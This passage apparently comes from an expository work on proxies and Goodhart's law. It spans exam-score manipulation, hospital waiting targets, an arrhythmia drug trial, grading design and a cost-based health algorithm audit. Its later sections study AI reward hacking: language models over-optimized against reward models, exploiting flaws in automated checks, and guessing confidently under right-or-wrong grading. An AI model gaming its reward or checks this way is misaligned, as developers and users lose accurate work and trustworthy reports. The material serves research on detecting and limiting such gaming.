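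Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found sharp breaks in the distribution of scores at both cutoffs. Pupils are unlikely to have produced these breaks by aiming for a 65, because only the markers had the charts that convert correct answers into final scores. To measure manipulation, researchers use scores further from the cutoff to estimate how many papers would fall on each side of it without manipulation. For example, if they expect 1,000 papers just below 65 and 1,000 just above, but the records contain 580 and 1,420, teachers have raised 420 of the 1,000 papers that should have failed, or 42%. Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers raised more than 40% of the papers that should have fallen just below the cutoffs in core subjects between 2004 and 2010, or about 6% of all the tests taken.

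State rules required schools to mark maths and science papers a second time if they had scored between 60 and 64. Even an honest second marker will raise the pass rate under this rule, because re-marking can correct mistakes that cost a pupil the pass but not mistakes that gave a pupil the pass. This could explain some of the breaks, but they appeared in every subject, including those the rule did not cover.

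Two reforms helped identify the cause. In 2011 New York told schools to stop re-marking papers just below the cutoffs, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it sent the papers to teachers from other schools, and manipulation disappeared without the state having to change the cutoffs or what a pass was worth.

Dee and colleagues found little sign that schools raised exam scores to protect their ratings. Campbell might have expected such cheating, since his law predicts corruption wherever people use an indicator for decisions. Some schools raised the scores on 24% of the papers near a cutoff and others on almost 60%, and neither school accountability systems nor performance pay explained the difference. The share depended partly on which teachers marked the exam, and the researchers think that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Black and Hispanic pupils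 had their scores raised more often, almost entirely because more of them scored near a cutoff.

Dee and colleagues also used the reforms to estimate how the extra marks affected pupils. They compared how outcomes changed after the reforms for pupils who scored near a cutoff and for those who did not. Having a score raised over the cutoff increased a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points, from about 79%. It reduced the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, from about 37%.

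Both effects make sense if one separates a pass from the knowledge it stands for. The state awards diplomas based on passes, so a false pass helps a pupil graduate as much as a true one does. But advanced maths requires the knowledge, and a pupil who passes algebra with a teacher's help may go on without understanding it, whereas one who fails has to study it again. The pupils whom a false pass helped to graduate were probably close to dropping out, and those it left unprepared for advanced maths probably were not, so a single average would have hidden the harm.

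Studies from other countries provide some support. Dee and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which an inflated grade added six months to a year of education, and a Romanian one in which cameras in exam rooms reduced both fraud and poor pupils' access to college. They also cite a study in which pupils from middle schools where cheating had occurred later dropped out more often. None of these estimates accounts for how false passes make every diploma less informative to employers.

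### Pupils near the proficiency line

Teachers can also respond to a cutoff by teaching differently. Suppose a teacher has enough time to raise pupils' scores by 30 points in total. The teacher could bring ten pupils who are three points short up to the line, or one pupil who is 30 points short. If the district judges the school by the number of pupils who reach the line, the first choice counts for ten times as much. That choice also does nothing for a pupil who is already well above the line.

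In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for this pattern in Chicago. The city introduced its own accountability system in 1996, and the federal No Child Left Behind Act followed in 2002. Both held schools responsible for the share of pupils who scored above a set standard. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils who took a test after a reform with earlier pupils who had similar previous scores and took the same test when it mattered less.

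After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the distribution scored higher in reading and maths than similar pupils had before. The lowest-scoring fifth gained little or nothing, and may have done worse in maths. The evidence for the highest-scoring pupils was mixed. These results are consistent with teachers shifting their attention towards pupils near the line. However, the researchers did not observe how teachers spent their time, and other things could have changed between one year's pupils and the next.

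This may not count as gaming. The pupils in the middle did better on the test, probably in part because they learned more, and no one falsified a label. But a school's pass rate can rise while its weakest pupils learn nothing extra, so the rate is a poor proxy for the progress of all pupils. Looking for a pile-up of falsified scores wouldn't reveal this problem, because the scores are genuine.

### England's four-hour target

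In the early 2000s the British government told English hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Managers who missed targets like this one could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood noted a large improvement in the reported figures. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more patients were coming.

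Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. In a week when the government measured waits, hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled routine operations. Some left patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident of treating them in time, so that the clock started later. Ambulance services had a target of reaching most life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Some recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just under that limit, and staff had "corrected" some of the times. Much of this evidence came from surveys and inspections, and it couldn't show how much of the reported improvement was false. Bevan and Hood criticized the government partly for not auditing the figures well enough for anyone to know.

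Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the question in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), using hospital records from later years, when hospitals reported waits all year round. They found a large spike in patients leaving the emergency department just before the four-hour limit. They used waits far from the target to estimate the distribution without it, and concluded that the target had shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to wards, some of whom they would otherwise have sent home. Part of this increase was distortion, because admitting a patient ends the measured wait.

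Patients affected by the waiting-time target were about 14% less likely to die within 30 days. If 30 in every 1,000 would have died without the target, that is about four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye used differences in patients' illness and hospital crowding to argue that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved these lives. Directly comparing patients on either side of the cutoff would have been misleading because staff chose whom to hurry. The estimate instead depends on correctly reconstructing what would have happened without the target.

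Both findings can hold because falsified records and faster treatment can produce the same spike. An ambulance service can create one by changing 8:20 to 7:55 on a form, and a hospital can create one by treating patients 20 minutes sooner. To distinguish them, researchers need a second measure that is hard to alter, such as deaths. The two findings also cover different people. Hospital records of emergency patients are unlikely to show what happened to people kept outside in ambulances or those whose operations were cancelled. The target could therefore have saved lives inside the department while hospitals gamed it by keeping other patients outside, and the net effect on all patients could be smaller than 14%.

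### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The four-hour target could save lives despite the gaming because waiting itself seems to harm patients. When a proxy only predicts the outcome, changing the proxy may not affect the outcome. This is the causal mechanism from the theorems on selection. For irregular heartbeats, changing the proxy made the outcome worse.

People who have had a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. By the 1980s cardiologists knew that patients with many such beats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed them. Many prescribed the drugs, expecting that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation in patients who had survived a heart attack and averaged at least six extra beats an hour.

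Before assigning anyone to a group, the doctors tried up to three drugs on each patient (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) until one removed at least 80% of the extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to continue the drug that had worked or take an identical-looking placebo. By the measure doctors had been using, treatment had therefore already succeeded in everyone who received it.

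The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989 because too many patients were dying. Debra Echt and colleagues published the full results for these two drugs in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
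| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, causing about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs had suppressed on the monitors. Echt and colleagues could not say why. The trial continued with moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not. The investigators ended that part early as well.

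Doctors could not have learned from ordinary practice that the drugs increased deaths. A cardiologist with 20 such patients would expect between one and two deaths in ten months with the drugs and a little under one without them. Either number would seem like bad luck in people with damaged hearts. Pooling the records of many cardiologists would not have helped, because doctors gave the drugs to the patients who worried them most. Any excess deaths among treated patients could have reflected how ill they already were.

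Comparing patients who responded to the drugs with those who did not would have made the drugs look helpful. A later analysis of the trial's patients by Sidney Goldstein and colleagues (1995) found that those whose extra beats were easy to suppress were less likely to die of an irregular heartbeat, probably because their hearts were healthier to begin with. A cardiologist who correctly noticed that patients did well when the drug worked would still have been wrong to prescribe it. The designs described earlier could not solve this problem, because doctors followed no sharp cutoff that treated similar patients differently. Random assignment was needed to separate the effect of the drugs from the effect of the patients' existing health.

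### Finer lines or broader ones

Changing the categories would not have helped the heart patients, because the doctors were wrong about what the beats meant. But where people move cases across a cutoff, the obvious remedy is to reduce the benefit of crossing it.

Suppose a school's marks are evenly spread, with ten papers for each mark. A teacher who wants to help values a pass at 12 units, and each mark added brings three units of worry about being caught. The teacher will therefore lift any paper up to four marks short of a pass, which is about 40 papers, by an average of two marks. If the single pass is replaced with four grades above a fail, and each of the four lines is worth only three units, the teacher will lift papers up to one mark short of each line. That is still about 40 papers, but the average lift is half a mark, so total inflation falls from 80 marks to 20.

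Finer categories do better still if any tampering with a paper carries a risk. If each altered paper brings a further penalty of three units, however small the change, the teacher with one line will still raise about 30 papers, while the teacher with four lines will raise none. The Regents exams fit this pattern loosely. Some colleges and schools used scores of 75 and 85 for admission to courses, and Dee and colleagues found a small amount of manipulation at those scores too, but much less than at 55 and 65, where more was at stake.

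In *Sizing Up Categories*, the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell (2021) calls this approach *splitting*. She argues that the opposite, *lumping*, is sometimes a better answer to gaming, though she agrees that splitting is the intuitive one. People have less reason to try to get into a category if its advantages and disadvantages offset each other.

Her example is insurance, where customers who know they are bad risks are the most eager to buy. Suppose frail customers have a 60% chance of dying early and robust ones a 20% chance. A policy that pays £100 on an early death costs the insurer an average of £60 for a frail customer and £20 for a robust one, so if both pay the same price, the frail customer gets a better deal. If the policy also pays £50 to anyone who lives to be old, the average costs become £80 and £60. The gap falls from £40 to £20, which halves the advantage of knowing that one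 is frail.

A school could apply the same idea to its pass mark by making a pass in algebra also commit the pupil to the next maths course. A kind teacher might then hesitate to add two marks, because the pupil would have to cope with harder material. Fennell doesn't claim that broader categories are generally better. They still treat unlike cases alike, and an offset works only if the people doing the sorting care about both of the effects it balances.

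In *Grading Exams: 100, 99, 98, … or A, B, C?* (2010), Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos give another reason for using broad categories. They assume that students care mainly about how they rank against one another, and show that broad grades then often make students work harder than exact marks do.

In a hypothetical class of one strong student and one weak one, the strong student scores 71 to 90 with work and 61 to 70 without it. The weak student scores 41 to 60 with work and 21 to 40 without it. All marks in each range are equally likely. If the teacher announces exact marks, the strong student always comes first, so neither can improve their rank by working.

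Suppose the teacher announces only letter grades, with an A for marks above 80, a B for 41 to 80 and a C for anything lower. The strong student now gets an A half the time by working, but without work always gets a B, the same as a weak student who works. The weak student also has a reason to work, since a B ties the strong student whenever the strong student misses the A. If the teacher lowered the bar for an A to 70, the strong student would get one every time by working, and the weak student would again have no chance of catching up. Dubey and Geanakoplos prove more generally that when students differ widely in ability, the best fixed grading scale is always coarse and awards fewer As than there are top students.

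Students who care about learning, or about what an employer will infer from an exact mark, would respond differently. In the model, students can also improve their grades only by working. But the cutoff at 80 that gives a strong student a reason to study also gives a sympathetic marker, like those in New York, a reason to raise a 79 to an 81.

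## Training experiments on machine learning systems given imperfect labels

Training adjusts a machine learning system to fit its labels, whereas teachers and doctors decide for themselves how to respond to a cutoff. Researchers can also repeat the training with different labels while keeping everything else the same, which they cannot do with a school.

An image classifier gives each class a probability, and training moves those probabilities toward the label. Suppose it gives a blurry picture a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, and the label is "cat". The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label, here −log 0.9, or about 0.105. Each training step slightly changes the network's internal numbers to reduce this loss. The push on each class's score equals its target (1 for the labeled class, 0 for the other) minus its current probability,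 which is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for "cat" and 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 for "dog". This push reaches zero only when the classifier gives "cat" 100%, however blurry the picture is.

### Pictures that score highly and look like nothing

The one-feature face classifier described earlier gives its highest scores to pictures unlike any real face. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found the same behaviour in real networks. They took AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and searched automatically for pictures that scored as highly as possible in each class. The network gave the resulting pictures a median probability of 88% for the intended class, similar to that for natural photographs, although people could not recognise most of the objects.

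The pictures did, however, share some features with the objects they were labeled as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues think this happened because a classifier trained on labels only has to tell classes apart. A feature unique to one class is enough for a high score, even if the rest of the object is missing. Yudkowsky's "Magical Categories" had warned of a similar problem, in which a learned concept fits every training photo but fails on pictures unlike those photos.

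To make AlexNet harder to fool, Nguyen and colleagues added pictures that had fooled it to the training data as a separate class. A new search for fooling pictures then reached a median confidence of only 11.7%. But the retrained network had partly learned to recognise the style of the image generator. It put 45 of 70 pictures that people had made with the same kind of generator in the new class, even though those pictures showed recognisable things. For a smaller network that reads handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference.

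In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment with AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They searched among both regular patterns and pictures that look like random noise. The table gives the median probability for the intended class.

| Network | Patterns | Patterns, after retraining | Noise | Noise, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91% | 84% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
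| ResNet-50 | 52% | 60% | 80% | 3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79% | 75% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

Retraining clearly worked in one case out of six. AlexNet's large improvement in the original experiment did not recur, perhaps because it had depended on a new class about seven times as large as the others. The newest design, ViT-B/16, was the easiest to fool with noise. Freiberger and Kun (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, found a similar weakness in models that match pictures to captions, where a single unrecognisable picture can get top scores for many captions.

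The classifiers can still sort ordinary photographs well, which almost never look like these pictures. The errors matter when something searches for high scores, as happens when developers use a learned score as a reward.

### Labels that keep people's disagreement

A single label leaves out how much people disagreed. Suppose 40 out of 50 people call the blurry picture a cat and 10 call it a dog. A *soft label* keeps these proportions as targets of 0.8 and 0.2. The push on "cat" is now 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, the opposite of the push from the single label. Training on the majority answer makes the classifier more confident than the people who supplied the labels.

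In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 small pictures in ten classes, about 51 per picture. They trained eight network designs on single labels and on soft labels based on these judgements. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on new pictures from the same source. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set chosen to be much less like the training pictures, where, for example, an ibex counted as a deer.

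Soft labels improved the networks' probability estimates more than their accuracy. On the unfamiliar set, the average loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8, so the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct class rose from about 6% to 17%. Networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

Single labels lose information when they always record the majority answer, but they need not lose it when they are drawn at random from people's answers. In some of Peterson and colleagues' comparisons, randomly drawn labels did about as well as soft labels, which record the share of people who gave each answer. If 80% of people label an image "cat" and 20% label it "dog", many random draws will produce about the same proportions, so the average training signal is about the same as with the soft label.

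Asking 50 people instead of one also corrects wrong labels, which may be another reason for the improvement. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects using handwritten digits and about six new judgements per image. They trained some networks on the new majority labels and others on soft labels made from the same judgements. On digits that people disagreed about, the soft labels were better by roughly one to four percentage points, depending on the network. They think the larger benefit, especially on hard cases, is in *calibration*, the match between a network's stated probabilities and how often its predictions are right.

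Soft labels produced by another model are a doubtful substitute for soft labels from people. Pavlovic and colleagues had people re-label a set of deliberately ambiguous digits whose original soft labels came from a model. People's most common answer differed from the model's on about a third of the digits.

Developers who have only majority labels can still recover some of the benefit by correcting a trained classifier's confidence. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested this on the pictures Peterson and colleagues used, approximating soft targets from the majority labels. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured against randomly drawn human answers, fell from 4.29% to 1.57% for one network and from 4.48% to 2.37% for another.

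### From comparisons to a reward

Developers can't list the correct answers to a request such as "write a kind letter", so they show people two answers and ask which is better. A reward model then learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. If A scores one point more than B, that chance is 73%. Each time someone prefers A, training raises a and lowers b.

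A label such as "A is better" doesn't record how much better. But if people sometimes disagree, one can infer the size of the gap from how often they do. A 73% majority suggests a gap of one point, and a 95% majority suggests a gap of about three. If a judge always picks the better answer, however small the gap, the labels give only the order of the answers.

Developers can use a trained reward model to select strongly for high-scoring answers in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, they train the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

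### The gold-model experiment

Measuring how far this selection can go before it does harm would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It scored pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

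The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The square root is a natural choice because, for normally distributed scores, the best possible gain is proportional to it. Two formulas fit the gold score's gain R well:

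best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score improves early on, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. Both values depend on the method and the proxy.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, that distance corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Halving β would double the peak gain to 2.5, but reaching it would take about 200 billion answers, which nobody would generate in practice. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

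A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit a lot of data after the fact. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000 and found that its prediction held.

As proxies grew larger, β fell roughly in line with the logarithm of their size, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a large improvement, but going over the same ones four times gave none. With a larger language model and the same proxy, optimisation raised the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same distance.

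They also tested the penalty on drift from the starting policy. In their setting, it acted only like early stopping. The gold score at any given drift was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on other training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more drift than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a drift limit that suits one method can't simply be reused for the other.

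Independent normal noise would only make the gains in the gold score smaller than the proxy predicted, so it can't explain why the score fell. The researchers attribute most of the fall to the extremal mechanism, meaning answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Heavy-tailed noise could also stop the gains, as the theorems on selection show.

The gold model stands in for human judges, who make mistakes, such as preferring an answer that only looks right. The experiment measures how well a proxy recovers the labels and doesn't account for these mistakes, so the full gap between a reward and what people want is probably larger than the measured gap.

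### What later experiments add

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, using another model's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The evidence for a decline is therefore stronger than the evidence for either exact curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

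The original experiment found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with a proxy rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train it.

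Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. A set of M comparisons includes at most 2M answers and gives no information about any others, so nobody can use it to do better, on average, than find the best of those 2M. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M answers is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. This limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%.

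The same argument suggests that the useful amount of drift, measured as KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

The formula accounted for between 97% and 99% of the variation in the peaks when the labels were accurate. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the figure fell only to about 95% or 96%. For the smallest proxy, however, a logarithm fitted about as well as its square root. The theory also explains why quality would level off better than why it would fall, because it assumes an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected quality, and optimising such a proxy never makes the answers worse on average. The researchers have yet to test the rule with human judgements or by retraining a language model.

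A developer who gets fresh comparisons during training can do better than the fixed-proxy curves suggest. Suppose the developer splits the total distance d into k equal stretches and trains a new proxy for each. If every proxy is as good for its own stretch as the first was, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate from their fitted curve that the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single proxy. Going from one proxy to two adds 0.69βd, and adding the same amount again takes four proxies in total. They did not test this prediction. Retraining the proxy also does not reduce the ordinary noise captured by α.

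### Why the true reward can turn down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for the downturn that doesn't depend on noise or unfamiliar cases. For example, a cleaning robot might spend a share *a* of the day on floors and a share *b* on windows, where *a* + *b* is at most 1. Its owner values 2*a* + *b*, but the reward is *a* + 2*b*.

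The robot starts idle, and training moves it in the direction that raises the reward fastest, which adds two minutes of windows for each minute of floors. The owner gains from both. When the day is full, the robot spends a third of it on floors and two-thirds on windows, and the owner's value is 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33. Training can then raise the reward only by moving time from floors to windows. This raises the reward from 1.67 to 2 but lowers the owner's value from 1.33 to 1.

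Karwowski and colleagues show that, in any problem with a finite number of situations and actions, optimising a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and any reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid increases both. When the path reaches a face, it has to bend, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further bend may also do this, so the risk grows with more optimisation.

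The researchers measured how often the true reward rose and then fell as a proxy was maximised. They used small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, with randomly generated rewards. The pattern appeared in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest it did not, so even a poor proxy was often safe to maximise. The exact share means little outside these environments, because it depends on how far apart the researchers set the true and proxy rewards.

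The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is known to be at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain in the steepest direction. For the robot, the angle is 37 degrees and the steepest gain is √5, or 2.24, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. Moving time from floors to windows gains only 0.71 per unit of distance, so training stops when the day is full, before the owner loses anything.

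The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It has to allow for every true reward within the angle, so it can stop even when the actual one would have kept rising. If the robot's owner valued a + 3b, stopping would leave a value of 2.33 when 3 was available. A tighter limit on the angle would reduce this loss, but if the limit is wrong, the rule may not prevent a fall.

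Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation because developers can't locate the point of harm in advance. The stopping rule from Karwowski and colleagues is only a partial counterexample, because it requires an estimate of the angle between the proxy and true rewards. They suggest estimating it with an expensive but trustworthy measure, such as expert judgement. A developer who has such a measure could also use it to watch for the downturn directly, as in the gold-model experiment. The argument for a limit is strongest where no trustworthy measure exists, or where a single failure would be too harmful to risk.

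### Pass-or-fail checks on hard tasks

For mathematics problems and computer programs, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check. The check might compare a final answer with a stored one or run a program's tests, giving a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A pleasant tone can't raise this reward, but the check still makes mistakes, since tests can miss a bug or reject a program that works.

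Suppose a check accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 attempts are correct, it accepts 475 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, so 95% of those it accepts are correct. If the task is so hard that only ten of the 1,000 are correct, it accepts about 9.5 correct answers and 49.5 wrong ones.

| Attempts that are correct | Accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
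| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The check is the same in every row, but it is a less reliable label on harder tasks because there are many more wrong answers for it to accept by mistake. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct again when only 1% of attempts are correct, the check could accept no more than about one in 2,000 wrong answers.

How much this harms training depends on whether the mistakes are random. Suppose developers keep the accepted attempts, retrain the model to produce answers in the same proportions and then repeat the process. If the check's mistakes are random, a correct answer is always 19 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. The share of correct answers then rises from 1% to 16%, 78% and 99% over three rounds, even though the label is poor.

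Now suppose that the wrong answers the check accepts all share a flaw it never catches. The first round again ends with 16% correct, but the other 84% now have the flaw. The check accepts all of the flawed answers and only 95% of the correct ones, so the correct share falls to about 15% in the next round and keeps shrinking. The pass rate rises from 6% to 99% after a single round, compared with 20% for random mistakes, so someone who looked only at the pass rate would prefer the check that misses the flaw.

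### Several judges with the same blind spots

A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. When 1% of attempts are correct, requiring them to pass two independent checks instead of one raises the share of accepted attempts that are correct from 16% to 78%. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, it adds almost nothing.

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces error less when the models' errors are correlated. If each model has an error variance of 1 and the errors are uncorrelated, the average of five has an error variance of 0.2. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average of five has an error variance of 0.6, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, since they learn from the same mistakes and omissions.

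In *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that using a group of reward models reduced reward hacking, but some failures remained because all the models in a group made similar errors. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier searched for pictures that would fool three differently designed classifiers at once. The three classifiers' average probability had a median of 65%, compared with 88% for one network, and it still reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

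### Grading that rewards a guess

Grading can be free of mistakes and still reward the wrong behavior. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right, even one in 365 for a stranger's birthday, scores higher on average by guessing. The researchers argue that this helps explain why models confidently state false things.

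Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting four right and 36 wrong. Right-or-wrong grading puts the guessing model ahead by 64 to 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the model that responded "I don't know" is ahead by 60 to 28.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and should decline. They argue for the rule from incentives and do not show how much training under it would reduce false statements.

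A related remedy is to have the model state its confidence as well as its answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues trained language models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, stating a confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p), or p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The researchers reported much better calibration than with right-or-wrong rewards and no loss of accuracy.

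This works only if the correctness label is right. With the imperfect check described above, a model that gave accurate probabilities of passing would assign about 99% confidence to answers with the flaw that the check misses.

### Partial credit

Pass-or-fail rewards can also fail to provide a training signal on hard tasks. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce those that beat the group's average. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight will contain no success 92% of the time. Even a perfect check then gives all eight the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

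A graded reward separates attempts that a single cutoff would treat alike. One version adds up points for each item an answer satisfies on a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "mentions the risk of infection". In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues found that training on rubrics gave better results on medical questions than training on a single overall rating. Their medical test also graded answers with rubrics, so the comparison may favour a model that has learned to satisfy lists of criteria.

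Partial credit can also reward the wrong answer. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine easy criteria and one point for the correct diagnosis. An answer that meets the easy criteria but gets the diagnosis wrong earns 9 out of 10, while an answer that gives only the correct diagnosis earns 1. A pass-or-fail check on the diagnosis would reverse that ranking. The developer could fix this case by giving the diagnosis more weight than the other nine criteria combined, but would have to know beforehand which criterion matters most.

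## Audits of the labels used to steer and score working AI systems

In most training experiments, researchers know what is wrong with the labels because they introduced the faults themselves. When a system is already in use, someone has to look for faults by auditing its labels against a more direct measurement of the goal.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so many health systems use an algorithm to decide whom to offer them to. By industry estimates, companies and hospitals apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They examined its scores and the medical records for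 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The health systems wanted to find patients with the greatest medical needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the number of active chronic conditions in each patient's records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore typically had to be sicker to get the same score.

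The averages for all patients help to explain why.

| Yearly average | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions, but their care cost only 12% more. They had fewer routine visits and more emergencies. This fits the researchers' explanation that unequal access to care leads the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

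The algorithm's developers built it to predict cost, and according to slides about the project from SCAN Health Plan, it did so accurately for both Black and white patients. An auditor who compared predicted with actual cost would have found nothing wrong, because the discrepancy was between cost and illness. The slides list two reasons for this discrepancy: white patients have better access to care, and the health system treats Black patients differently. Comparing cost with illness can't show how much each reason contributes.

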